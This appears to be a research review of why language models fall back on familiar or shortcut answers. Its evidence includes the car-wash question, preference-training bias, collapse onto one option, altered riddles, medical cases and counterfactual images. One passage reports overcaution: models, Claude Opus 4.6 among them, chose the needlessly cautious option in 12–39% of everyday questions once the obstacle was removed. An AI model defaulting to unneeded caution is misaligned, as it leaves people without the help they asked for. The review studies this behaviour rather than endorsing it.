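P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ [π(shortcut pair) / π(correct pair)] × [C(shortcut) / C(correct)] ≳ 1

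Here C is the probability that a pair produces its own answer once the model has settled on that pair, and ≳ means "is at least roughly". If the shortcut pair was 50 times as common in training and the two values of C are equal, the wrong answer is about 50 times as likely as the right one.

The error can arise at either step. In the car-wash question, the model picks the wrong key. Another prompt asks which physicist did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Here the key is relevant, but text about relativity so often names Einstein that the model may retrieve his name and miss the word "not".

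### Does the prompt shift the odds?

The theorem depends on the strong assumption that, once the prompt has brought up the two candidates, nothing else in it changes the odds between them. In terms of Bayes' rule, this fixes the strength of the evidence at 1 to 1, so the odds afterwards equal the odds beforehand. The shortcut is by definition the more frequent pair, and the theorem also assumes that C is at least as high for the shortcut, so the conclusion follows almost directly. Experiments are needed to show whether models behave this way.

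Hu and colleagues expect the assumption to fail when the two keys have often appeared together in training, because the model can then learn which key matters in which context. They also give a weaker version of the result, in which the prompt can raise or lower each pair's weight by at most a factor of B, and the shortcut still wins if its prior advantage exceeds B². If B = 10, the prompt can shift the odds by at most a factor of 100, so a prior advantage of more than 100 to 1 is enough.

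The car-wash question allows a direct test. It spread on social media in February 2026, when four chat assistants recommended walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the question to seven open models and measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

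None of the models treated the need for the car as decisive. If they had, they would have favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve for both destinations, but was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. On the study's logarithmic scale, the difference was between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model, which means that mentioning a car wash multiplied the odds of driving by somewhere between 7 and 24,000.

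The strong assumption is therefore wrong for this question, since the purpose of the trip does shift the odds, in some models by a lot. But the shift was often too small. Six of the seven models still preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Bayes' rule would also produce a constant shift on a logarithmic scale, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The weaker version of the theorem, in which the prompt has a limited effect, fits these results much better.

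The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It only weakly preferred walking, with odds of about 2.5 to 1, even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. The car wash shifted the odds towards driving by an average factor of about 12, which was enough to reverse them. A correct answer to the car-wash question therefore does not show that a model treats the need for the car as decisive.

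To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden obstacle, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp. Ten models, most of them newer and larger, rarely missed the obstacle. But when it was gone, they still chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question with an obstacle correctly but got 18% of trials wrong when the obstacle was removed. It seems to default to caution in these cases, so a model's default is not always the quick and obvious option.

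The wording around the question can also affect which answer the model gives. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the prompt required the model to write down the situation and the task before it answered. In one set-up, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. It had described the task in terms of the car in all 17, and in terms of the person in the other three. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with this kind of prompt. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts like those in commercial products, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one prompt and in six of 20 with another.

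### Is it really frequency?

These experiments show a familiar or striking cue competing with the rest of the prompt, but not that the cue is strong because it was frequent in training. Nobody has counted how often these models' training data link short distances with walking, and outsiders cannot do so for most commercial models.

Hu and colleagues tested one simple form of the frequency explanation. Their test set, TrapQA, includes questions that describe a scientist and offer two names, and models chose the wrong name in 2.5% to 37% of cases. In all eight set-ups, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply chose the name that appeared more often in their training data. For example, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous, and 13.5%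 of the time otherwise.

The researchers conclude that the shortcut must be a more specific association, such as one between a person and a prize or a university. That is compatible with their theory, which concerns pairs of keys and tasks, but they could not count such associations. The result also fits the account of learning, because a model has probably learned more about a famous scientist and can more easily rule that person out when the description does not match.

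In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) attribute the car-wash error to what stands out in the prompt. They tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers to each that could prompt a calculation. The models made more errors on requests with more numbers. Frequency in training could explain why models respond to numbers by calculating, but so could post-training, which uses many math problems with a single checkable answer.

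Wu and colleagues also argue that the models had the necessary common sense but failed to use it. When the researchers asked about the obstacle without the misleading task, the models could often identify it. However, this check covered cases where a model had already mentioned the problem but gone along with the request, so it is weaker evidence about cases where the model never mentioned the problem.

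### Preference for typical text

Post-training seems to strengthen the habits of pretraining in one respect, though it could in principle correct them. In a common form of post-training, people compare or rate answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The language model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the pretrained model.

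Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people's ratings contain a typicality bias, meaning a preference for familiar text over unusual text of the same quality. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. The researchers express the bias as an extra term in the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log P(answer under the base model) + noise

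The base model's probability measures how typical an answer is. If α is zero, raters care only about quality. If it is positive, they also give typical answers a bonus.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more typical answer in a pair as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another.

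This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organization or relevance, and a well-written answer may also be more probable. Some of the bonus may therefore reflect real quality that the correctness rating does not measure.

Even a modest bonus can have a large effect. Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. When several answers are equally good, the best policy for the language model is to raise the base model's probabilities to a power γ and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

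P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer under the base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

For example, raters might judge three jokes equally good while the base model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 89%, 11% and 0.4%, so the trained model would rarely produce the third joke.

This could help explain why the models in Parikh's survey preferred "carrot" to the more common word "potato". The formula amplifies whichever answer the base model gives the highest probability after a request to name a vegetable, which isn't necessarily the most frequent word overall.

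### Collapse onto one option

The effect is easiest to measure when a prompt states how often each answer should appear. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of the calls. When they asked for A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A every time, yet when they asked for the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Because the model can state a distribution that its answers across calls don't follow, asking for several answers with their probabilities can bring back some variety.

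Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, cannot repair this failure, although it is the usual remedy for repetitive answers. For some prompts, the gap between the first and second options was so large that restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

To find out where the collapse comes from, Jang and colleagues compared three post-trained models with their base versions. They measured the distance between the requested and the actual distribution on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen after post-training. The base models were already unreliable, and post-training made them much worse on average, although the post-trained Llama did better than its base version on one of the five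 tests.

More training alone does not have this effect. A version of Qwen with much more pretraining, mainly on code, matched the requested distributions slightly better than the base model did. The researchers also took the parameter change from post-training and added fractions of it to the base model. The larger the fraction, the further the answers moved from the requested distribution.

Typicality bias in preference data cannot be the whole explanation. Mistral's developers say they post-trained the model only on demonstrations, without reinforcement learning from human preferences, and it collapsed too. OLMo 2's developers released a version from every stage of training, so researchers can follow how the model changes from one stage to the next.

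| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.236 |
| After demonstrations of good answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences | 0.411 |
| After training on answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

Training on preferences accounts for less than half of the total increase, and the earlier training on demonstrations accounts for nearly as much. Because each stage built on the last, the figures do not show what any one stage would have done alone.

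Other evidence suggests a larger role for preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on demonstrations preserved the diversity of answers, while training on preferences reduced it. The two results may be compatible because they measure different things. Liu counted the different meanings among a model's answers, whereas Jang and colleagues measured how well answers matched a stated distribution. A model could still give varied answers to open questions yet be unable to choose at random.

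The pull could also have a simpler cause than typicality bias. Most post-training scores each answer separately. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the others, a model earns the highest average reward by always giving that answer. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead, so that variety can earn a reward, but they did not test this. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias next to another proposed cause, sharpening, in which training makes a model more confident in the answers it already favoured.

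Frequency does not determine which option a model collapses onto. Five other families of models each favoured a different number between 1 and 100 (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1), although much of their training text probably overlaps. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6 and found that most favoured the option labelled C when the labels carried no meaning. When offered "yes", "no" and "maybe", models tended to choose "maybe". Post-training can therefore make a model settle on one answer even when nothing in the question makes that answer more familiar than the others.

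## What do models do with new problems that look like familiar ones?

Models often answer a new problem as if it were the familiar one it resembles, though some do this much more than others. Researchers measure this by comparing a model's answers to well-known problems with its answers to altered versions of them.

### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini and colleagues tested 30 pairs of riddles, each made up of an original and a version that differs by only a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solver has to explain how, and the answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick. Another original, "Feed me I live, give me water I die", describes fire. In the altered version water makes the thing thrive, so "a plant" is a correct answer.

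Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. A hundred adults at Princeton University answered six items each, on paper and with no time limit.

| | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models treated the question as a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. People tended to make the opposite mistake, taking the question literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real riddles.

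These percentages count any answer that works logically, such as saying that the horse is named Sunday and leaves on a Monday. The researchers originally planned to accept only the intended answers. By that stricter standard, people solved 36.7% of the real riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones, while the models still did much worse on the altered riddles than on the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers, and its scores closely matched a person's on a sample of 240.

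The models probably beat people on the real riddles in large part because they remembered the answers. The researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining people had to solve riddles that a model could recall. The conditions may have favored people on the altered riddles, because people could think for as long as they liked while the models had extended reasoning switched off.

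To find out which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. A shorter opening often fitted several riddles, and a longer one left little to complete except a stock question such as "How is that possible?" All nine models could finish a riddle about an echo almost exactly, but there were other riddles that none of them could finish.

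Better recall of the original riddles was associated with more errors on the altered ones, but the effect was modest on average. For a model with a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle, recalling the original one standard deviation better would lower that chance to about 43%. The results for individual models also show that recall is only part of the explanation.

| Model | Riddles completed almost word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered versions |
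|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized the same number of riddles, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude only 35%. A model that has memorized a riddle therefore does not necessarily repeat the original answer when the riddle is changed. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average score on the altered riddles would be about 46%.

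Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also weaken the objection that models are right to expect a trick in a riddle, because they show that a model can expect one and still check whether it is there. The researchers estimate that it looked for a trick in 98% of its answers to real riddles but only 3% of its answers to altered ones. For people, the figures were 63% and 12%. The objection still partly holds for the altered riddles that end with "How is that possible?", because that question implies that something needs explaining.

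The study covers only riddles, and the researchers do not know which features of a riddle lead models to look for a trick. The results also do not show whether more reasoning would have corrected the errors.

### Recall or inability?

A model can fail an altered puzzle for reasons unrelated to the original, such as being unable to solve the new version or mistaking the change for a typo. Three 2025 collections of altered puzzles address these possibilities differently.

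Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 79.4% of the originals but only 17.5% of the easy versions, while o3 fell less, from 87.6% to 74.2%. To check whether the models were able to solve the easy versions, the researchers rewrote 64 of them in new settings, and every model did better.

Four people also read eight models' solutions to the easy puzzles and looked for material that belonged to the original puzzles. They found it in 34 to 80 of each model's 97 solutions. In the most extreme cases, a wrong solution was almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 40 of these and o1 produced 22.

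Some solutions with this leftover material still reached the right answer, so a test that marks only final answers would miss it. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered that the animals could all end up the same colour. It reached that answer by applying the argument about remainders that proves the original puzzle impossible, and finding that the argument no longer ruled the outcome out. It never described the simple pairing that solves the new version.

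Resemblance does not explain every error, however. Even in the new settings, the nine models got between 20% and 52% of the easy puzzles wrong. They may have recognized the old puzzle, since the logic stayed the same, or they may have had other difficulties. In the same paper, models also made many mistakes on long but simple tasks with no famous version, such as counting several words in a paragraph.

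In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented RoR-Bench, a collection of mostly primary-school problems in Chinese. They chose problems that leading models could already solve and changed a condition in each so that it needed a different method. One original problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 kilometres apart and drive toward each other. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

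On the 158 pairs of text problems, models scored an average of 52 percentage points lower on the altered versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 86% to 23%. To test whether models were silently correcting the alterations as if they were typing errors, the researchers told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and should be read literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41%, but the average gap across models narrowed only from 52 points to 47. Silent correction may therefore explain some of o1's failures, but few of the failures overall.

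A possible weakness of RoR-Bench is that 32 of the altered text problems have no solution. To get these right, a model has to reject the question, which is a different skill from noticing a changed detail. o1 got 14% of them right and DeepSeek-R1 got 3%. But these problems do not account for the overall result, since without them o1 would have scored about 34% on the altered problems and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%. A more serious gap is that RoR-Bench has no disguised versions of the altered problems, so it cannot show how many of them the models could have solved if the problems had not resembled famous ones.

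Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 puzzles that models solved almost perfectly. The best model, o3, got 60% of the variants right, and GPT-4o got 30%. The evidence that models were recalling the original solutions comes mainly from what they wrote. In one of the original puzzles, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each walks along an edge in a random direction. The chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so none can collide, but GPT, Gemini and Claude models still answered 3/4.

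One of the models told the user that it was reading "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable guess because the variant is oddly worded. Other answers are harder to defend. In another familiar puzzle, a room full of lions is safe because the lions have not eaten for three years and must be dead. When the variant changed three years to three days, a model still recommended that room and said the lions would probably be dead.

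| Study | Example of the drop from original to altered items | Main evidence that recall caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Malek and colleagues | o3: 88% to 74% | Models did better when the same logic appeared in a new setting |
| Yan and colleagues | o1: 86% to 30% | Models could solve the originals, and most of the gap remained when they knew there were no typing errors |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | o3: nearly 100% to 60% | Wrong answers repeated the original solutions |
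| Fascendini and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6: 98% to 35% | Better recall of a riddle went with more errors on its altered version |

The size of the drop depends heavily on which puzzles the researchers chose and how they changed them, so none of these figures is a general error rate for new problems. The strongest evidence comes from the puzzles in new settings, because that comparison changes how closely a puzzle resembles a familiar one while keeping its logic the same.

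### Diagnoses and everyday choices

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient has most of the signs of one disease and a crucial sign of another. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair began with a case in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the few details that pointed to the correct diagnosis with details that pointed to the other one, and left the rest of the case unchanged.

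Their main measure is the bias trap rate, which considers only the cases that a model can diagnose in their original form:

bias trap rate = pairs where the model gives the original diagnosis both times / pairs where it diagnoses the original correctly

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. For 52% of these, it gave the same diagnosis after the evidence changed. It gave the new correct diagnosis for 29% and a third diagnosis for the remaining 19%. In more than 35% of the errors the researchers examined, GPT-5 ignored the crucial symptoms completely.

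Two checks suggest that the altered cases were sound. At least two of three models had to agree that the new details pointed to the new diagnosis, and four doctors approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs. The three models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both did badly when they had to find the diagnosis themselves. They may have been able to recognize the right diagnosis when shown it, although agreeing with a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding one.

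These errors are weaker evidence of a pull than the errors on famous puzzles. The original cases were close calls, so a model might repeat its first diagnosis only because it cannot tell the two diseases apart. Bias trap rates were high for diseases such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which can look like common conditions such as anxiety and flu. Models that favor common diagnoses would show this pattern, but the study has no counts from training data to test that explanation.

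Hu and colleagues tested models on 500 questions about everyday decisions. In each one, as in the car wash question, the tempting option cannot work. They started from a dataset of words that people associate with each other to find the tempting options. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of the questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

The researchers used 2,925 questions about scientists to distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from errors caused by failing to use it. Each question gives a description that broadly fits two similar scientists, then one fact that rules one of them out. The researchers also asked the models about the relevant facts separately. For many of the errors, the model had answered these separate questions correctly, so it knew enough to choose the right scientist.

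Neither part of this test compares each question with an unaltered original, so the error rates include mistakes that have nothing to do with a familiar answer. Still, the rates differ greatly between models on the same questions. One model's error rate was 3.6%, so a familiar or tempting answer rarely misled it.

### Pictures with a changed detail

Models can give the familiar answer even when the picture they are shown contradicts it. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models pictures of familiar things with a detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three or a chicken with three legs. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On questions about the altered pictures, which mostly required counting, they averaged 17% accuracy, and 76% of their answers would have been correct for the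 familiar version. When an animal had an extra leg, they counted its legs correctly 2% of the time.

The models seem to have had the information they needed. The researchers could determine the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the output of the parts of the models that process images. Removing the background from the pictures raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and more than halved the share of familiar answers. The background had apparently helped the models recognize the subject, which encouraged them to give the usual number.

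However, some of the pictures were difficult for other reasons. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. The models may also have missed some details, such as the logos on cars, because of their small size.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests people and models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and a rabbit with four ears, with four possible answers to each question. People had only a few seconds to look, but were right about 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones.

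On altered pictures, 77% of the models' errors were the usual number for the subject. If the models were simply bad at counting, their errors should have been spread over several wrong numbers. Models also gave the usual number much more often when a part was missing, such as one of a dog's legs (64% to 67% of the time), than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%).

Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" hardly changed the results, so the familiar answer did not come from the wording of the question. When the researchers blurred everything in the picture except the parts to count, accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. But those parts can still reveal the subject, since a feathered wing obviously belongs to a bird.

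Models can make this kind of error even when the subject is unfamiliar, as an experiment by Vo and colleagues shows. They invented grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a pattern, then changed one cell. Models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers were the number that fit the pattern. The models could not have learned these particular patterns in training. A strong pattern in a picture can therefore mislead a model much as a common fact can, so not every error of this kind is evidence that the model's answer was frequent in its training data.

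### Are larger and newer models better?

Chen and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's size and how well it avoided repeating the original diagnosis when the case was altered. They also argue that larger models can be more vulnerable, because they learn typical patterns so well that contrary evidence has less effect. A selection of their results supports the finding about size better than it supports this explanation. The last column gives the share of correctly diagnosed originals for which the model also got the altered case right.

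| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Originals correct | Bias trap rate | Altered case also correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 7 | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21% |
| Lingshu-32B | 32 | 27.7% | 54.2% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 44.1% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not public | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | not public | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% |
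| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% |

Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a much lower bias trap rate than GPT-5, but it was also less likely to get the altered case right, because it often gave a different wrong diagnosis. A low bias trap rate can therefore reflect weak diagnosis rather than careful reading. The Qwen3 results are the fairest test of the effect of size, because they compare models from one family. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters helped, but going from 32 to 235 billion made almost no difference.

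The results for counting are more favorable. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better on altered images in every open family they tested at several sizes, except Gemma 3. But Vo and colleagues found that in two older families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger versions gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones.

The riddle results suggest why size can have either effect. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of the real riddles than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, but fewer of the altered ones. Opus had also memorized about four times as many riddles as Haiku. A more capable model may both remember the familiar answer more strongly and be better at seeing that it no longer fits, and the result depends on which effect is stronger.

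Newer models have improved, though unevenly. In the study by Malek and colleagues, accuracy on the easy versions of puzzles rose from 17.5% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 62.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86%, compared with 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.4 solved 43%, no better than the older GPT-4.1 at 46%. In *CounterCount*, Claude Sonnet 5 did best on ordinary pictures, with 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model that is probably much smaller than the leading commercial systems, scored 64.6% on the altered pictures.

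These differences make it hard to treat the pull as a fixed property of language models. They also mean that a high score on familiar problems doesn't reliably predict which model will adjust its answer when a problem has changed.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering can help a model recognize that a familiar solution no longer fits. In the most encouraging result, o3 solved 73% of the originals and 75% of the easy versions of the 64 puzzles that Malek and colleagues used to compare settings. Its accuracy did not drop on the easy versions, but their answers are obvious, so they should have been easier than the originals, and o3 may still have been pulled toward the familiar solutions.

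Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report better results for reasoning models, but each of their comparisons involves two different models.

| Reasoning model | Correct on variants | Model used for comparison | Correct on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% | GPT-4o | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |

The models in each row differ in training and general ability as well as in reasoning, so reasoning may account for only part of the difference.

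Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test. Yan and colleagues did this with two models and found that reasoning helped both solve the original problems but did little to make them notice when a problem had been altered. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 74% to 82% on the original problems, but only from 21% to 24% on the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 77% to 80% on the originals and fell from 27% to 25% on the altered problems.

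Alzahrani and colleagues tested newer models on altered pictures and found an average improvement of 3.8 percentage points. They used a small and a large model from each of two families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They allowed up to 16,384 tokens for each answer, so a lack of space for reasoning is unlikely to explain why the gain was so small.

One possible reason is that models don't always use the reasoning available to them. In the experiments by Vo and colleagues, o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions. o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the pictures, but did so for only 30% of the questions. If a model treats a question as easy because it recognizes the subject, it may stop before examining the detail that makes the question unusual.

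When models did reason for longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. Models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, so the decline does not prove that too much reasoning causes errors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues saw a similar ambiguity in small open models. On wrong answers, Qwen averaged 51 steps and Llama averaged five, yet Qwen was the most accurate of the five open models they tested. A long chain of reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign that an answer is right or wrong.

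Most of the evidence on reasoning comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, ran with reasoning switched off. Their results show that the familiar answer still strongly affects responses given without reasoning, but they are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond when allowed to reason.

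## Can models produce something new from what they have seen?

Models can combine what they have learned into results that no training text contains, and in 2026 some of those results settled famous problems in mathematics. But researchers can rarely tell from an answer alone whether a model recalled it or worked it out, so they have developed several ways to check.

### Searching for copies

The most direct way to check whether a model's output is new is to search for it in the training data. Researchers give a model the opening of a training passage and check whether it continues the passage word for word. Gan and colleagues describe a stricter test, which counts a passage as memorized only if a much shorter prompt can elicit it. If ten words are enough to produce a 200-word speech, most of the speech must come from the model, not the prompt.

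A model can reproduce a training sequence exactly without having memorized it. For example, a model that has learned to count will continue "1, 2, 3" just as a training document does. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* raises this objection to the usual tests for memorization, since general patterns in the data can be enough to predict a particular sequence.

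Researchers can also count the word sequences in a model's output that never occur in the training text. However, new wording can express an old idea, and the count depends on the prompt. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, found that larger Pythia models produced more new pairings of phrases when translating. Merrill and colleagues had earlier found that larger models write less novel text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts explain the difference. Unlike the translation prompts, Merrill's came from the same collection as the training text, which may have encouraged recall.

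Both methods examine finished models, which differ in many ways besides how much they memorized. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) instead trained sets of models that differed only in how strongly training pushed them to memorize. They added 50 questions with answers from each of five benchmarks to the training data and held back 950 others. Accuracy on the added questions rose with the pressure to memorize in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. From the lowest setting to the highest, it rose by an average of about 21 percentage points for the largest model and 10 for the smallest. The extra memorization hardly changed accuracy on the held-back questions. Even under strong pressure to memorize, the models recalled frequent passages more easily than rare ones.

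Memorization has long been hard to separate from generalization. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, defined it roughly as learning with only a little generalization and acknowledged that nobody had a clear boundary between the two.

### A measure of degree

Wang and colleagues measure how closely a model's probabilities follow the statistics of its training data. They first find pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and count them in the corpus:

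P(answer phrase | question phrase) in the corpus = documents that contain both / occurrences of the question phrase

They then compare these figures with the probabilities that the language model gives to the same answers:

distributional memorization = ρ(log P in the corpus, log P in the model)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has to name the birthplaces of four writers.

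| Writer and birthplace | Probability in the corpus | Rank | Probability in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, Stratford | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Dante, Florence | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Cervantes, Alcalá | 0.02 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Ovid, Sulmona | 0.001 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 2, and for n items without ties the formula is:

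ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

The model's confidence therefore follows the corpus closely, though not perfectly.

In the real experiments, the correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 with short phrases and grew with model size. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it was weaker for questions that needed reasoning than for those that needed only knowledge, and it fell as models grew, even though their scores improved. For translation and school mathematics, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

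The mathematics result is the least informative, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of memorization, so they count a low correlation as generalization, but a model with random probabilities would have one too on any task. A high correlation is also ambiguous, since a model might work out an answer that happens to be common. Correlation is most useful together with accuracy. For example, larger models do better on the exam while following the corpus less closely.

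Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for each task to make them either more like pretraining text or less like it. All five models they tested did better on trivia with the more familiar wording. OLMo-7B, for instance, got 36.4% right, compared with 29.8% with the unfamiliar wording. On school mathematics, the models always did better with the unfamiliar wording, but by at most 1.6 percentage points.

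### Which documents does an answer depend on?

A correlation with the whole corpus does not identify the documents from which a model learned to answer a question. Removing a document, retraining the model and comparing the answers would reliably show that document's effect, but repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions, which estimate this effect without retraining. The study covered two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions per model.

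The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. But they found many of the intermediate results elsewhere in the 5 million documents, so the models could have relied on them.

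The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions mostly showed how to carry out a procedure. When a question asked for the slope of a line between two points, influential documents included JavaScript code that calculates slopes and a textbook exercise with the formula. Explanations like these appeared in the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions shared few influential documents, since a page about the height of Everest doesn't help a model answer when a library opened.

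On average, each document also contributed less to a mathematical answer than to a factual one. This is consistent with a model learning a procedure from many examples and then applying it to new numbers, which is a modest kind of novelty because the model has already learned the procedure.

Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so the models may have copied their reasoning from rare documents outside it. The researchers think this unlikely, because the influential documents were plainly relevant and similar reasoning questions depended on the same documents. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents. Still, the study tested only easy tasks that the models already did well, and it did not cover post-training. The researchers do not deny that models sometimes retrieve their reasoning from memory.

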